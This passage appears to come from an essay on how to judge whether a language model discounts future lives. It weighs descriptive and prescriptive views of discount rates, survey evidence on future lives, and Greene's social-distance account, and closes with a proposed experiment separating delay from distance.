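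That makes 2% a poor standard for judging how a model weighs lives. Most of it comes from ηg, the allowance for growing wealth, which is a reason to discount money rather than lives. The relevant expert figure is δ, though even δ can reflect more than pure time preference. Experts who defended a positive δ most often cited the chance of a catastrophe that leaves no future people to benefit. That reason also doesn't apply when a question guarantees the later rescue.

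### What people prefer or what they should prefer

Choosing among these figures partly repeats an old argument about how governments should set discount rates. On the descriptive view, the rate should reflect people's actual preferences. On the prescriptive view, it should come from moral reasoning, which supporters of this view usually think leads to no pure time preference. Greene (2024) traces both positions in *Social bias, not time bias*. The economist Stephen Marglin argued in 1962 that overriding people's time preferences would be "an authoritarian rejection of individual preferences". Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, argued in 1982 that policymakers have no more reason to copy people's impatience than their inability to think rationally about large numbers.

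Goodin's comparison fits the surveys of future lives worryingly well, since some respondents seem to have ignored the numbers. Marglin's objection is strong when voters both bear a policy's costs and receive its benefits, but Cowen and Parfit's reply applies when the people affected have no vote.

The descriptive view also requires specifying which preferences to use. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) contrasts an average yearly discount rate of about 33% in studies of individuals with about 5% in models of whole economies. When lives are at stake, answers can also depend on how the question is worded. In Frederick's 2003 survey, 64% of respondents thought a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But when he asked how many lives saved in 100 years would match 100 saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a yearly discount rate of 1.2%.

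Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that these answers are consistent because two deaths can be equally bad even if people have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. Similarly, a parent can have a stronger duty to her own child without thinking that other children's deaths matter less. In another of Frederick's questions, one programme saved 55 people now and 105 in 25 years, while the other saved 100 now and 50 in 25 years. The second saved ten fewer people in total, but 54% chose it. Anyone who makes that choice purely because of when the lives are saved has an annual discount rate above 0.8%.

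Few experts hold either view purely. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes the choice of a discount rate as partly factual and partly a matter of fairness between generations. Nesje and colleagues asked economists and philosophers how much weight moral considerations should have relative to facts such as market returns. The median answer was 70% among economists and 80% among philosophers.

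Greene argues in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* for zero time discounting as the normative standard. Zero is a convenient benchmark for models because it doesn't depend on who was surveyed. But it is fair only for questions that state the rescue is certain, since doubt about the rescue can produce a discount by itself.

Lloyd rejects a zero discount rate even as a moral standard. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in 70 years. Many people he consulted thought she should save the 5,000, which implies a discount rate above about 0.26% a year. These informal conversations are weak evidence of public opinion, but the case shows that someone can reject a zero rate without accepting rates nearly as steep as those in the surveys.

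### Time or social distance

In *Social bias, not time bias* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*), Greene proposes that both sides have misdescribed what people do. He argues that people favour those who feel socially close to them, and give less weight to future generations because they feel distant. On this view, the date of a death has little effect of its own.

Greene first argues that people seem to prefer having things sooner mainly when the experiences are their own. In experiments, this preference shrank or disappeared when people considered someone else's experiences, and it weakened for events that nobody experiences. It also seems to depend on having to wait. Someone offered one cookie now or two in ten hours may take the one. But if she will be unconscious for those ten hours and feel that only seconds have passed, the delay loses most of its effect. Nobody waits through the centuries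 after their own death, so Greene thinks impatience poorly explains how people treat later generations.

He also argues for interpreting people charitably. Caring less about someone just because of a date seems arbitrary, whereas people often defend caring more about family or community. Cleopatra might have refused to give up a dessert to save a stranger in 1522 but given it up for a future queen, and it is hard to believe that she would have cared even less about a stranger in 2022.

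Psychologists already measure this kind of bias. They ask people to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, then offer choices such as $25 for themselves or $100 for the person in a given position on the list. They vary the amounts to find an indifference point for each position. The resulting curve is hyperbolic, like many curves for delay. Some of these researchers think time affects such choices only by making people feel more distant.

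This could explain why discount rates fall as the delay grows, since a stranger born in 200 years may feel hardly more distant than one born in 150. It fits short delays less well, because most of the people a programme would save in five years are alive today and are no more distant from the respondent than the strangers it would save now. Yet the American surveys found their steepest discounting over five years. Doubts about the programme may explain some of this. *Time Bias and Altruism* (Sung, 2023) suggests another possible reason, arguing that people can care more about the near future of others than about their distant future, as they do with their own.

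If social distance were the whole explanation, the number of later lives that people want in exchange for one life now should eventually stop rising. In Maryland it rose from 6 at 25 years to 44 at 100 years, with no sign of levelling off. Even levelling off would not settle the matter, because it would also fit the view that closeness in time itself strengthens the duty to save. Lloyd holds that view and argues that the weight on distant people should level off above zero.

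To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to vary social distance and delay separately. They could ask people to choose between saving 100 strangers abroad now and 200 people in their own town in 25 years, then swap the places. A model has no town of its own, so its version of the question would have to name both places. Researchers would also first need to measure how the model weighs the two places with no delay, as Mazeika and colleagues did for countries. If the model's discount rate changed with the places named, a single rate for future lives would misdescribe its choices.
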